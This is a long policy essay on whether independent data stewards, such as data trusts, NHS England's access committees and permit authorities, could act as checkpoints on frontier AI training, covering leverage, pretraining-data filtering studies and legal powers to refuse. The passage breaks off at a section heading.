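# Independent data stewards as a checkpoint on frontier model training

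## What data stewards do and where they could stand in AI training

A data steward is a body that decides, on behalf of other people, who may use a set of data and for what purpose. Health research has relied on such bodies for many years because researchers can't ask every patient about every study. The steward reviews each request and approves it, approves it with limits, or refuses it. It counts as independent when the people who gain from the data's use are not the only ones who appoint it, pay it, give it information or can remove it.

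Some researchers also want to give stewards a say over AI training. A steward would then be a checkpoint, a point at which training needs someone else's permission. These researchers are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether a steward could stop or shape the development of such a model depends first on where the developer needs something the steward has.

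### From raw data to a released model

A training run is the computation that fits a model to data. The model makes a prediction, and the software measures the error and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, divides the whole process into stages that overlap in practice.

Developers begin by gathering and cleaning data. They remove duplicates, and they can also filter out private material or dangerous knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images for its model Claude Opus 5. Some of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from the company's own web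 crawler. Anthropic also licensed material from rightsholders, obtained private datasets from other third parties, acquired physical texts, used users' conversations with their permission, and generated synthetic data with other models.

In the next stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on this broad collection for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has wide knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this stage particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing power or training data. A steward that wants to refuse has to do so before handing over a dataset, because a developer that already has its own copy needs no further help from the steward.

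Post-training then shapes the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples from one field. The report's example is a large collection of radiological images, the kind of data a hospital's steward controls. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. What counts as good depends on human preferences or on an automatic check, as with a maths problem or a piece of code. Anthropic hires people through data-work platforms to compare answers and to try to make the model misbehave, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers can also train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which is called distillation.

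Finally, the developer adds filters and tools, tests the result, and releases it to the public or only to its own staff. The developer then updates it, often using data from users or connecting it to an outside database.

| Stage | Data the developer may need from others | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Web pages, books, licensed collections, restricted records | Site owners, publishers, database owners, data stewards |
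| Pretraining | New batches of the same material | The same holders, until they hand over a copy |
| Post-training | Specialist records, human judgements, other models' answers | Record holders and their stewards, data-work firms, rival developers |
| Release and updates | Private test questions, user conversations, live databases | Test owners, users, database owners |

Developers depend on many data holders, but only slightly on most of them. A publisher can withhold its books and a website owner can ask crawlers to stay away, and the training run goes ahead without them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when models are used, so a steward with a modest specialist dataset may matter more than its share of the total tokens suggests.

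### Three kinds of steward, and what they can do

In a data trust, trustees hold data, or rights over it, and owe a legal duty to the people it concerns. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust for AI training data. It takes the idea from ordinary trusts, where a board manages money or land and must act only in the interests of those who entrusted it. The trustees' duty distinguishes a trust from related arrangements, such as the data cooperatives and community regimes listed in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Members own a data cooperative much as they own a credit union, and Indigenous peoples use community regimes to assert collective control over data about them.

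A data access committee is a panel that reviews each request to use a controlled dataset. Genetics has hundreds of them. *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) describes 16 committees at one American database that could approve a request, reject it or send it back for revision. It also covers 212 committees on a European archive. For most of these, the archive gave only the name of a contact person, so an outsider could not tell who sat on the committee or how it judged requests. These figures are more than a decade old, but they are a reason not to assume that a listed committee is a functioning panel.

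A permit authority is a public body with statutory power to grant or refuse permission to use data. One example is Findata, which issues permits for the reuse of Finnish health and social records. Because its power is statutory, Findata can issue permits for records that other organisations hold.

These labels don't determine how much power a body has. A veto is a binding refusal, and a condition is a binding limit on use, such as a requirement that the analysis take place inside the United Kingdom. Advice is not binding, so the organisation that receives it can go ahead anyway. Committees with very similar names and membership can differ in whether their decisions are binding, and for a checkpoint on AI training this difference matters more than what kind of steward it is.

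### One request, from enquiry to audit

A bowel cancer research programme in England is an ordinary example. The Health Research Authority's *The UK Colorectal Cancer Intelligence Hub* describes how the programme, with funding from Cancer Research UK, joins scattered records into a single repository, CORECT-R. The University of Oxford needed cancer registrations, hospital records and treatment data for the repository. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, holds these data.

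An applicant starts with an email saying which data it wants, why, and which organisations will take part. NHS England's *I want to make an application to access data* explains that staff then make a preliminary assessment of what legal, ethical and security evidence the applicant must supply, what access will cost and roughly how long it will take. If the use is novel or contentious, staff can seek early advice. The applicant files a formal application only after this assessment. Staff check more complex or riskier applications more closely, and if an application includes records from family doctors, a group representing those doctors may also review it.

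Some applications also go to the Advisory Group for Data. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026) minutes for June list independent specialists in ethics, information governance, research and general practice alongside NHS England staff. The group is the closest thing here to a data access committee, but it only advises NHS England, which makes the decision. CORECT-R appears in NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) because a member declared a professional link to it. A month later, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a separate body that considers uses of confidential patient information, looked at the same hub. Its *Minutes of the meeting of the Sub Committee* (2025) show a chair and three lay members going through Oxford's answers to questions they had asked when giving provisional support.

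Approval leads to a data sharing agreement, a contract that sets out the datasets, purpose, legal basis, security measures and means of access. The applicant's organisation must also have a broader framework contract in place. NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS)* page states that no data flows without a signed agreement. A public register, HDR UK's *Establishing a UK Colorectal Cancer Intelligence Hub*, gives 2 March 2023 as the latest approval date for CORECT-R.

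Approved users may then work in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where they analyse the data without taking it away, or they may receive the files by secure transfer. When the work ends, users of the environment follow a closure procedure, and those who received files must give NHS England a certificate of destruction. Oxford and a contractor store the CORECT-R data themselves, so after the handover NHS England relies mostly on the contract and on audits.

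NHS England audited Oxford by video conference in May 2026. It reported five breaches of the agreement and rated the overall risk as medium. Oxford had processed data outside the UK without telling NHS England, which it put right during the audit. Three other breaches concerned organisations to which Oxford may pass the data under sub-licences. Oxford had no published programme of audits for them and no public register of releases, and its training requirements for them fell short. NHS England had, in effect, delegated part of its job as steward to the hub's own access committee, which was a weaker steward. Nobody had reviewed the committee's terms of reference since 2022, and its minutes gave little explanation of why it had approved each sub-licensee.

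NHS England audited the University of Leeds a month later and found only one breach of an agreement, a missing rule about reporting data breaches immediately. It rated the risk as low. Two audits are too few to show how common breaches are, but they illustrate how such checks work. The Oxford report gives the university's own confirmation that the data had been used only for the agreed purposes. Nothing suggests that this was untrue, but a steward worried about a secret training run would want better evidence, and would want it sooner. The Oxford audit took place more than three years after the approval in the register, while pretraining takes weeks or months.

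### The Five Safes

The register files the CORECT-R request under headings such as "Safe People" and "Safe Projects". According to Understanding Patient Data, the Office for National Statistics and other data providers first developed the framework these headings come from. *The Five Safes* breaks an access decision into five questions. Is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible (projects)? Can the users be trusted (people)? Does the data itself carry a risk of disclosure (data)? Does the place where they work with the data limit unauthorised use and mistakes (settings)? Do the results reveal anything confidential (outputs)?

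HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* treats these as adjustable controls, so a steward can, for example, allow more sensitive data if it makes the setting stricter. The framework also helps classify lapses. Processing CORECT-R data abroad falls under settings, and poor training among sub-licensees falls under people.

The framework only partly fits AI training. Four of its questions deal mainly with protecting confidential data. A steward that feared a model might learn something dangerous would have to raise this under "projects", the only heading that covers whether the work should happen at all. "Outputs" is also hard to apply, because the framework was written with statistical results in mind. A table of averages is short enough for a person to check, whereas a trained model may have billions of weights and could reproduce parts of its data when prompted in the right way.

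### Why check data as well as chips and finished models

Governments could instead place a check on computing power, the obvious alternative. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that control over it can help regulators see who is developing what, direct resources towards beneficial uses and enforce prohibitions. Chan and colleagues, who argue for a data trust, concede that computing power is easier for governments to control than data because it is physical. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) favours using data as a means of control, but acknowledges that many people can use the same data at once, that excluding anyone is often hard, that data is easy to copy, and that artificial substitutes are increasingly available.

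The main reason to look at data is that a measure of computing power shows how big a training run is but very little about its content. The same chips, running for the same time, could train a model on novels or on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that it is outdated to see the largest models as the ones that drive risk, since a small model with the right specialist data can match a bigger one. Proponents of regulating by computing power also admit that better hardware and software keep lowering the cost of any given ability, so more and more risky models will fall below whatever threshold a regulator sets. A steward that receives a request for a specialist dataset can see part of what the threshold misses, namely what the model will learn from and what the developer says it is for.

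Tests before release measure what a model can do, which no steward can work out from an application form, but they come late. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It put safeguards on the general-access version, Fable 5.1. By then the model already had this ability. Someone could steal its weights, and the company's own staff could use them. Anthropic saves copies of its models during training and could test them, but most of the results it published come from the final versions, and it ran most of those tests itself.

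Data stewards could act before any of this. They could withhold records that the developer has no right to use, which is worth doing early because, as Chan and colleagues note, methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model are still developing. Stewards could also refuse uses that the people in the records would object to, and keep hazardous specialist datasets from developers with no good reason to have them.

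Data stewards could not foresee abilities that come from combining ordinary material. A model trained on trillions of words of public text may become good at something it did not learn from any single dataset, and no steward would have received a suspicious request to refuse. This is probably the most serious limit on the idea, so a data checkpoint makes sense as an addition to the other two checkpoints, not as a replacement for them.

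### Three tests for a checkpoint

Whether a particular steward could work as a checkpoint comes down to three tests.

A data steward has bargaining power only if the developer needs the data. Chan and colleagues note that one person who withholds data has practically none, because a few examples barely affect the finished model. Even the holder of a large collection can lack bargaining power if the developer can scrape, buy or generate substitute data. Oxford had no substitute, because England has only one national cancer registry.

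The steward must also be able to judge the request. The CORECT-R reviewers knew which disease, datasets and research programme the request covered. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot be that specific about the model's uses, because it does not know most of them. The reviewers would also need to understand how the data might change the model.

Somebody must also be able to enforce a refusal. This is easy for NHS England while it alone has the files, because no data is released unless it signs. Enforcement is harder once others have copies, as the Oxford audit shows, and harder still if the data is on the open web, where a developer can take it without asking.

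A steward has to pass all three tests. One that holds irreplaceable data but cannot judge the request would be guessing, and an expert panel whose refusal binds nobody can only advise.

No steward is publicly known to hold a veto over a training run for a general-purpose frontier model. In 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no initiative even to set up a data trust for training data. NHS England has a narrower power. It can refuse to give an AI developer its records, but the developer can still train its model without them. The nearest case to a veto is Foresight, a national health AI project in England that paused over its data, but it was never a general-purpose model.

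## Choosing data whose refusal would stop or change a training run

Most data holders are too small to have any leverage over a developer. To get around this, Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that nearly all the important training data be put under one public trust. Their plan shows how hard it is to make a developer depend on data it can already copy.

### A public trust for training data

The trust would scrape the internet continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and would clean and document what it collected. Where a site forbids scraping, the trust would ask the platform to let its users opt in. It would also take in the private data that people leave with companies such as Google and Meta, if users choose to transfer it or the government orders it. It would hold the ratings that paid workers give to models' answers as well. The collection was meant to be at least as good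 as anything a commercial developer could gather alone. A panel of experts from several disciplines would set apart material that posed safety risks.

Chan and colleagues had in mind a national body in a country with a lot of AI development, such as the United States or the United Kingdom. Its trustees would represent a wide range of society and report regularly to the legislature, but they would be independent of government in the way a central bank is. The proposal leaves the rest of the governance open. Commercial developers would get the data in return for audits, limits on how people can access the finished model, and a share of revenue. The revenue share would give the trust a financial interest in agreeing to requests for data. The money would go to artists and others whose work the models draw on or whose jobs they replace. The main purpose was redistribution, and the proposal paid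 little attention to stopping dangerous training runs.

Developers already scrape the web for themselves, so the trust needs some way to bring them in. Chan and colleagues thought a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists depend on it. They suggested a law under which a company would need the trust's authorisation to train a commercial model on scraped data. Without such a law, the trust could offer a label like Fair Trade for customers who care about these things. It could also make itself convenient, by doing the cleaning, reducing developers' liability and licensing pages that scrapers now copy without permission. (Most web pages carry no licence, which by default means all rights reserved.)

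A developer that signed up would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would have to check that it did. The trust could plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data, then test whether the model gives the secret answers. According to the proposal, nobody knows whether any version of this method is reliable, hard to detect and harmless to the model. The trust could also require the developer to hand over copies of the model saved during training, with a record of the data used between them. It would then repeat some of the training steps and compare the results. Repeating every step would mean redoing the whole training run, and no known way of choosing a sample comes with a security guarantee. If only the developer has the final weights, the trust can do little to confirm that the released model is the one it checked.

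Chan and colleagues acknowledge other risks. Setting up the trust would take much political will. Companies might lobby it or corrupt its board, a government might press it to release data for an intelligence agency's model, and developers might leak the data. The trust would also lose bargaining power if models became able to generate good training data, so they argued for setting it up early. It would struggle to keep track of small teams, too. This did not worry them because they wanted to counter the power of large companies, but it matters for safety because a small model trained on the right specialist data can also be dangerous.

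### A simple model of leverage

How much could such a body demand? A developer compares what it gets by accepting the steward's terms with what it gets by going elsewhere:

**Leverage = value with access − (value with substitute data − cost of the substitute − expected penalty for avoiding the steward)**

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is worth 100 to its developer if it trains on the steward's data. With substitute data the model is worth 90, the substitute costs 5, and the developer faces no penalty for bypassing the steward. The steward's leverage is then 100 − (90 − 5 − 0) = 15, so the developer will accept audits, delays and fees that cost it up to 15. If they cost 20, the developer will use the substitute, because that leaves it with 85 instead of 80.

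Suppose avoiding the steward carries an expected penalty of 50, for example a one-in-ten chance of losing 500. Walking away is then worth only 35, and leverage rises to 65.

This is leverage to impose conditions, and stopping a run takes more. In both examples a developer that meets a refusal trains anyway, because 85 and 35 are both better than nothing. The refusal stops the run only if the expected penalty is above 85. (Past that point the formula overstates the steward's power. The developer can always decide not to train, so it will never give up more than 100.)

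Data holders can also gain leverage by acting together. In another invented example, two hospital groups hold similar records, and a model is worth 100 with either set and 40 with neither. Neither group has leverage alone, because the developer can use the other's records. Together they have leverage of 60, because the model loses that much value if both refuse.

The public trust relies on both pooling and penalties. But it can't really pool pages that anyone can still fetch, so most of its leverage would have to come from the authorisation law and the chance of catching a developer that ignored it. Hausenloy and colleagues (2024) focused more on enforcement. Their 15 measures included "canary tokens", unique strings that a data holder plants to detect unauthorised use. They also wanted developers and data vendors to report on their datasets, and vendors to check who their customers are.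 These measures would raise the expected penalty for unauthorised use without requiring anyone to control all the data on the web.

### Would training stall without the web?

Chan and colleagues base their argument on the premise that training the most capable models would be "severely hindered" without the digital commons, their name for the writing, art, software and knowledge that people have put online. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute. Better web data has also made a large difference, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient, meaning that a model needed about a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score. The newest designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

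However, the 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and engineers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the gain therefore came from collecting more widely and choosing better among pages that anyone could fetch, which no single page owner could have prevented. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text.

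A developer that lost access to new pages would still have its old copies. It could train on them repeatedly, although Patel and Han point to evidence that training dozens of times on a small, well-chosen set works less well than training on a larger, rougher one. A trust founded now could slow the growth of training data but could not take back the data developers already have.

How much refusing pretraining data would hurt depends on how much progress still comes from pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which measures how badly each base model predicts unseen text, here from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures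 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

The slow years fit the premise poorly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and also attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

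Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate this using models whose weights anyone can download. Reasoning models built on base models with equal pretraining loss still improved over time, about half as fast as the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a steward that managed to freeze pretraining would slow progress by about half.

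Pretraining has evidently mattered more at OpenAI since February 2026, but the loss figures don't show why. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) says that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power in quick succession. If so, the company needed no new data from outside. Broader measures of ability have not jumped in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

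These studies are indirect evidence, because nobody in them withheld data from a frontier developer. Considering only the commons as a whole would overstate the trust's leverage, since any one steward would probably control at most part of it.

### What each kind of data is worth

The table gives rough judgements for a developer of general-purpose models. A company building a specialist medical or biological model would often lose much more from a refusal.

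| Data | Who controls it | What could replace it | Cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Millions of site owners | Other pages, archived copies | Almost none for one site, severe if all refused and old copies disappeared |
| Licensed works | Publishers and authors | Other titles, bought copies | Small, except for a unique archive |
| Users' data | The platform that collected it | Paid testers, simulated users | Small for most developers |
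| Expert-made tasks | Data-work firms and the experts | Other experts, automatic checks, AI ratings | Delay and higher fees |
| Synthetic data | Whoever runs the model that generates it | Another model's output | Small for a leading developer, larger for one that copies a rival |
| Clinical records | Hospitals, registries, permit authorities | Other countries' records, published research | Small |
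| Biological data | Laboratories, funders, databases | Public databases, new experiments | Small if the data is public, possibly large for new measurements |

For licensed works, the law changes the price of a substitute. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, roughly $3,000 a book. A large penalty for piracy pushes developers towards lawful copies, but it gives a publisher little power to refuse if the developer can buy the book in a shop.

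Companies often already have the user data they want to train on. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to stop using such data, but an outside steward has no say unless the law gives it one. This is why Chan and colleagues considered making transfer to the trust compulsory. They expected a voluntary scheme to suffer from inertia and lack of interest.

Expert-made tasks would be hard to use as a checkpoint because a developer can replace the experts who refuse, though they look more promising at first because post-training has contributed so much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. Someone has to supply the problems, but a developer can hire different experts or rely more on automatic checks. AI can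 also replace some human judgement. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback from a model made an assistant both more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone did. A professional association could ask its members not to write tasks for a developer, but the developer would need only a few who ignored the request.

The value of synthetic data is less clear. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited work in which generated pretraining data gave a good part of the benefit of human data. Patel and Han say that the leading developers now use synthetic data widely, but did not test whether it can enlarge a dataset without harming the model. If it can, most of the substitutes in the table will become cheaper every year. Synthetic data is a poor replacement for facts that nobody has measured yet. For example, even a million plausible generated patient records can't reveal a side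 effect that appears only in real ones.

Stewards have the most experience with clinical records, but withholding them gives stewards only limited leverage. A cancer repository like Oxford's needs these records, but the developer of a general-purpose model can teach it a great deal of medicine from journals and textbooks, and would probably lose little without one country's records. In biology, public databases already hold huge numbers of protein sequences and structures. Good datasets are scarce outside a few such areas, according to a National Academies report that *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises. A laboratory with new measurements of how a virus behaves may therefore have data that no developer can easily replace.

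### When a particular dataset does matter

All this supports the standard objection to data checkpoints, that general capability doesn't depend on any one dataset. A model learns to reason, write and code from so many sources that removing one makes little difference. For general capability, I think the objection is right, and a steward that tried to stop a frontier run by refusing its records would fail.

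Particular knowledge, by contrast, may come from only a few documents. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer could release a model's weights to the public without also releasing knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo safeguards added after pretraining, so the researchers tried to keep the model from learning this knowledge during pretraining.

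The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final phase of training to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

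The researchers then tested the models on questions about sensitive but fairly harmless biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On the original four-choice test, a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, so they used a harder version in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

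To see whether the knowledge would come back, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, but each attack took at most about 17 hours on two powerful chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the effect of filtering for less than $100.

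The condition about suitable data makes this interesting for a steward. The sensitive biology papers and accompanying test questions cost over $200,000 to prepare, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a good dataset. Computing is cheap by comparison. If they are right, controlling the data would make the safeguard considerably harder to undo.

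Maiwald and colleagues used free data to train protein language models with and without viral proteins. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot's base model learns from words. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the entries. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

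Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The researchers did not count the cost of finding the sequences because most of them are already public. A steward that put such a database behind a permit system today would do very little to restrict anyone who had a copy.

When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the damage stayed largely within those families, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for missing data by training on related viruses. But training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone partly restored the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, closing 63% of the gap in one set of tests and 33% in another. The original damage was also uneven. In the largest model's mutation tests, only the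 retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, showed a clear decline, and the influenza family showed almost none.

A model can also use information it was not trained on if that information is supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a biology paper along with each question, and the models answered well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic prevented this, but no defence they tried worked when an attacker combined extra training with supplied text. Keeping data out of training therefore does not solve the problem if the steward lets a developer connect the same data to a search tool. The steward could instead permit an arrangement that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for models whose weights stay private, in which the developer leaves the data out of the model and lets only trusted users consult it as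 a separate database.

Some developers already try to exclude hazardous data without a steward. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But filtering requires accurate labels for an enormous number of documents, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes as a critical challenge. Rathi and Radford (2026) add in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses useful material. A steward avoids much of this work when the hazardous data is a separate dataset that developers must request by name.

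Complete refusal may not always be the best answer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with a step that actively pushed a model away from medical text during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. A developer using this method on hazardous data would need some of the text that the steward was trying to withhold.

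### A narrow veto over hazardous biological data

Hazardous biological data is probably the strongest case for a veto, partly because the steward needs little leverage over an ordinary developer. A company that makes a general-purpose assistant loses little if it can't train on measurements of what makes a virus more transmissible, and if it trains without them, the steward has achieved its aim. An applicant that specifically wants the ability this data provides is harder to stop, and the steward's power over it depends on there being no other copy of the data.

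Several proposals from 2026 would control biological data according to its risk. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues argue for this in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type is expected to contribute to worrying abilities in a model trained on it, and proposes technical restrictions for each level. It also has a separate scheme for newly created data. A steward could do the most good there, because once a sequence has been in a public database for ten years, a permit system mostly can't stop people from using it.

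Other proposals cover related parts of the problem. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American security non-profit NTI, would restrict access to the finished tools and set rules for judging and verifying users. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, also recommends removing one class of content from pretraining, with an exception for researchers who check the filters, and opening another class to verified scientists with institutional oversight. *BioTIER* acknowledges that nobody has yet deployed this sort of user verification systematically for AI biosecurity.

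Reviewing each dataset separately could still miss risks that come from combining them. In a memo on biological data held by the US government, EBRC (2026) warns that individually low-risk records could together help someone reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics, and it argues for managed access across federal collections. To catch such combinations, a steward would have to consider what data an applicant already holds, which is harder than judging only the dataset in the application.

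People also disagree about how much data the controls should cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI supports tiered access to the very large biological datasets that researchers will generate in the coming years, but considers it an open question whether controls should stop at data linked to human pathogens. A narrow rule may miss useful substitutes, as the experiments with non-viral proteins suggest, while a broad one would require applications for more ordinary research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the most difficult example, because scientists urgently needed data on a new and dangerous virus in early 2020. Any steward with a veto over such data would need a way to release it within hours in an emergency, and would have to decide in advance who qualifies.

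## Giving a steward the legal power to refuse

A laboratory that has measured how a new virus spreads can keep its files to itself. It needs legal backing when someone else has a right to the files, when it has already shared them, or when a developer can get them elsewhere. Trust law, contract law, permit statutes and data protection law each provide some. The table shows roughly how they work in England and the EU, with the European Health Data Space as the example of a permit statute.

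| Source of power | Whom it binds | What the steward can refuse | Remedy for a breach | Reach over existing copies | Reach over developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust law | The trustees | Whatever their property or rights allow | Beneficiaries can sue the trustees or ask a court to replace them | Rare | Rare |
| Contract | Whoever signs | Access, and any use the terms exclude | Termination, damages, sometimes an injunction | Only if the holder of the copy signed | Yes if the developer signed, but a foreign court may have to enforce it |
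| Permit statute | Data holders and permit users | Applications that fail the legal criteria | Loss of the permit, exclusion, fines | None if the copy came from elsewhere | Yes, while the developer uses the steward's system |
| Data protection law | Anyone whose use of personal data falls under it | Nothing directly, but a regulator can ban or limit a use | Orders, fines, deletion | Yes, for personal data | Wide on paper, weak against firms with no local business |

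### Trusts

English courts strictly enforce a trustee's duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries, the people the trust serves. A trustee who owns shares in a developer and sells it access to the data must give up her profit, even if the beneficiaries lost nothing, unless they knew about the conflict and agreed to it.

The duty binds the trustee but not the developer, which has not agreed to it. Trust law therefore makes a steward more likely to refuse for the right reasons, but how effective the refusal is depends on what the trustees hold.

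In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed building trusts out of rights that people already have. Data protection law lets people ask a company for a copy of their data, object to some uses and sometimes have the data erased, but hardly anyone has time to do this with every company. In a bottom-up data trust, people would pool these rights and a professional trustee would use them for the whole group. Garrido-Merchán describes this as fiduciary control, meaning control with a duty of loyalty. People would choose among many such trusts. One might share records generously with medical researchers while another refused nearly everything. The public trust that Chan and colleagues proposed would instead be set up by a government and would collect most of its data without anyone joining.

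Data itself is hard to put into a trust because English law mostly does not treat information as property. In 1979 a court held that a student who took an exam paper, intending to return it, had not stolen the information in it. In 2014 the Court of Appeal decided that a company could not hold a client's electronic database as security for an unpaid bill, because nobody can possess a database in the way the law requires. A 2025 Act confirmed that digital things can be property in principle. But Parliament mainly had crypto-tokens in mind, which only one person can control at a time, whereas any number of people can hold the same patient record.

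Trustees can hold copyright or contractual rights, but data protection rights stay with the member. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 treats them as personal rights that nobody can waive, so a member can authorise a trustee to object for her but can also change her mind. The trustee's bargaining power then depends on how many users join. If a million of a platform's hundred million users join, and the trustee objects for all of them, the developer loses about 1% of the platform's data.

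The pilots did not get as far as a steward refusing anything. In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tried the idea on data about the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. Its legal advisers found trust law a poor fit, and the pilots mostly produced evidence of interest in some kind of independent steward. The Data Trusts Initiative, in which Delacroix and Lawrence took part, later funded three more pilots, on family doctors' records, a Scottish birth study and the Devon town of Brixham. These pilots worked on governance and on what people would accept. There is no public record of any pilot making an AI company change a training run.

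### Contracts, and who signs them

Most stewards that refuse to share data today rely on contract and on having the files. A contract can exclude almost any use. A hospital could forbid an applicant from training general-purpose models, insist on audits, or require the applicant to delete any model trained in breach of the terms.

If the applicant breaks the agreement, the steward can stop supplying data and sue. But damages normally compensate for financial loss, and a public registry whose records are used to train a chatbot may not have lost any money. An injunction would be more useful, if the steward finds out in time. The parties can also agree in advance on a fixed sum payable for a breach, which English courts will enforce unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

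Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, distinguish open datasets such as Wikipedia from gated ones such as UK Biobank, which gives researchers conditional access to biomedical data. They point out that monitoring whether developers have trained on shared resources is hard unless the developers are transparent about their data.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, so if a researcher leaks hospital files to a developer, the researcher's contract does not bind the developer. The law of confidence can reach a recipient who knows, or ought to know, that the information is confidential, but it no longer helps once the information is public. Website owners have a similar problem with their terms of use. When Meta sued the data company Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, a federal judge in California ruled in January 2024 that Meta's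 terms did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out.

Where a steward uses contracts, its power to refuse belongs to whoever decides whether to sign them. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data reports to the Senior Information Risk Owner, a senior official who makes the decision or delegates it. The Confidentiality Advisory Group doesn't make the decision either. It advises the Health Research Authority on research and the health secretary on other uses.

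Advice can still matter, because an official who ignores it may have to explain why when the minutes are published. But an official determined to support a national AI project can accept that embarrassment. Parliament could turn the advice into a veto by barring NHS England from signing certain agreements without the group's approval. NHS England could adopt the same rule as a policy, but it could drop the policy as soon as a refusal became inconvenient.

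### Permits under the European Health Data Space

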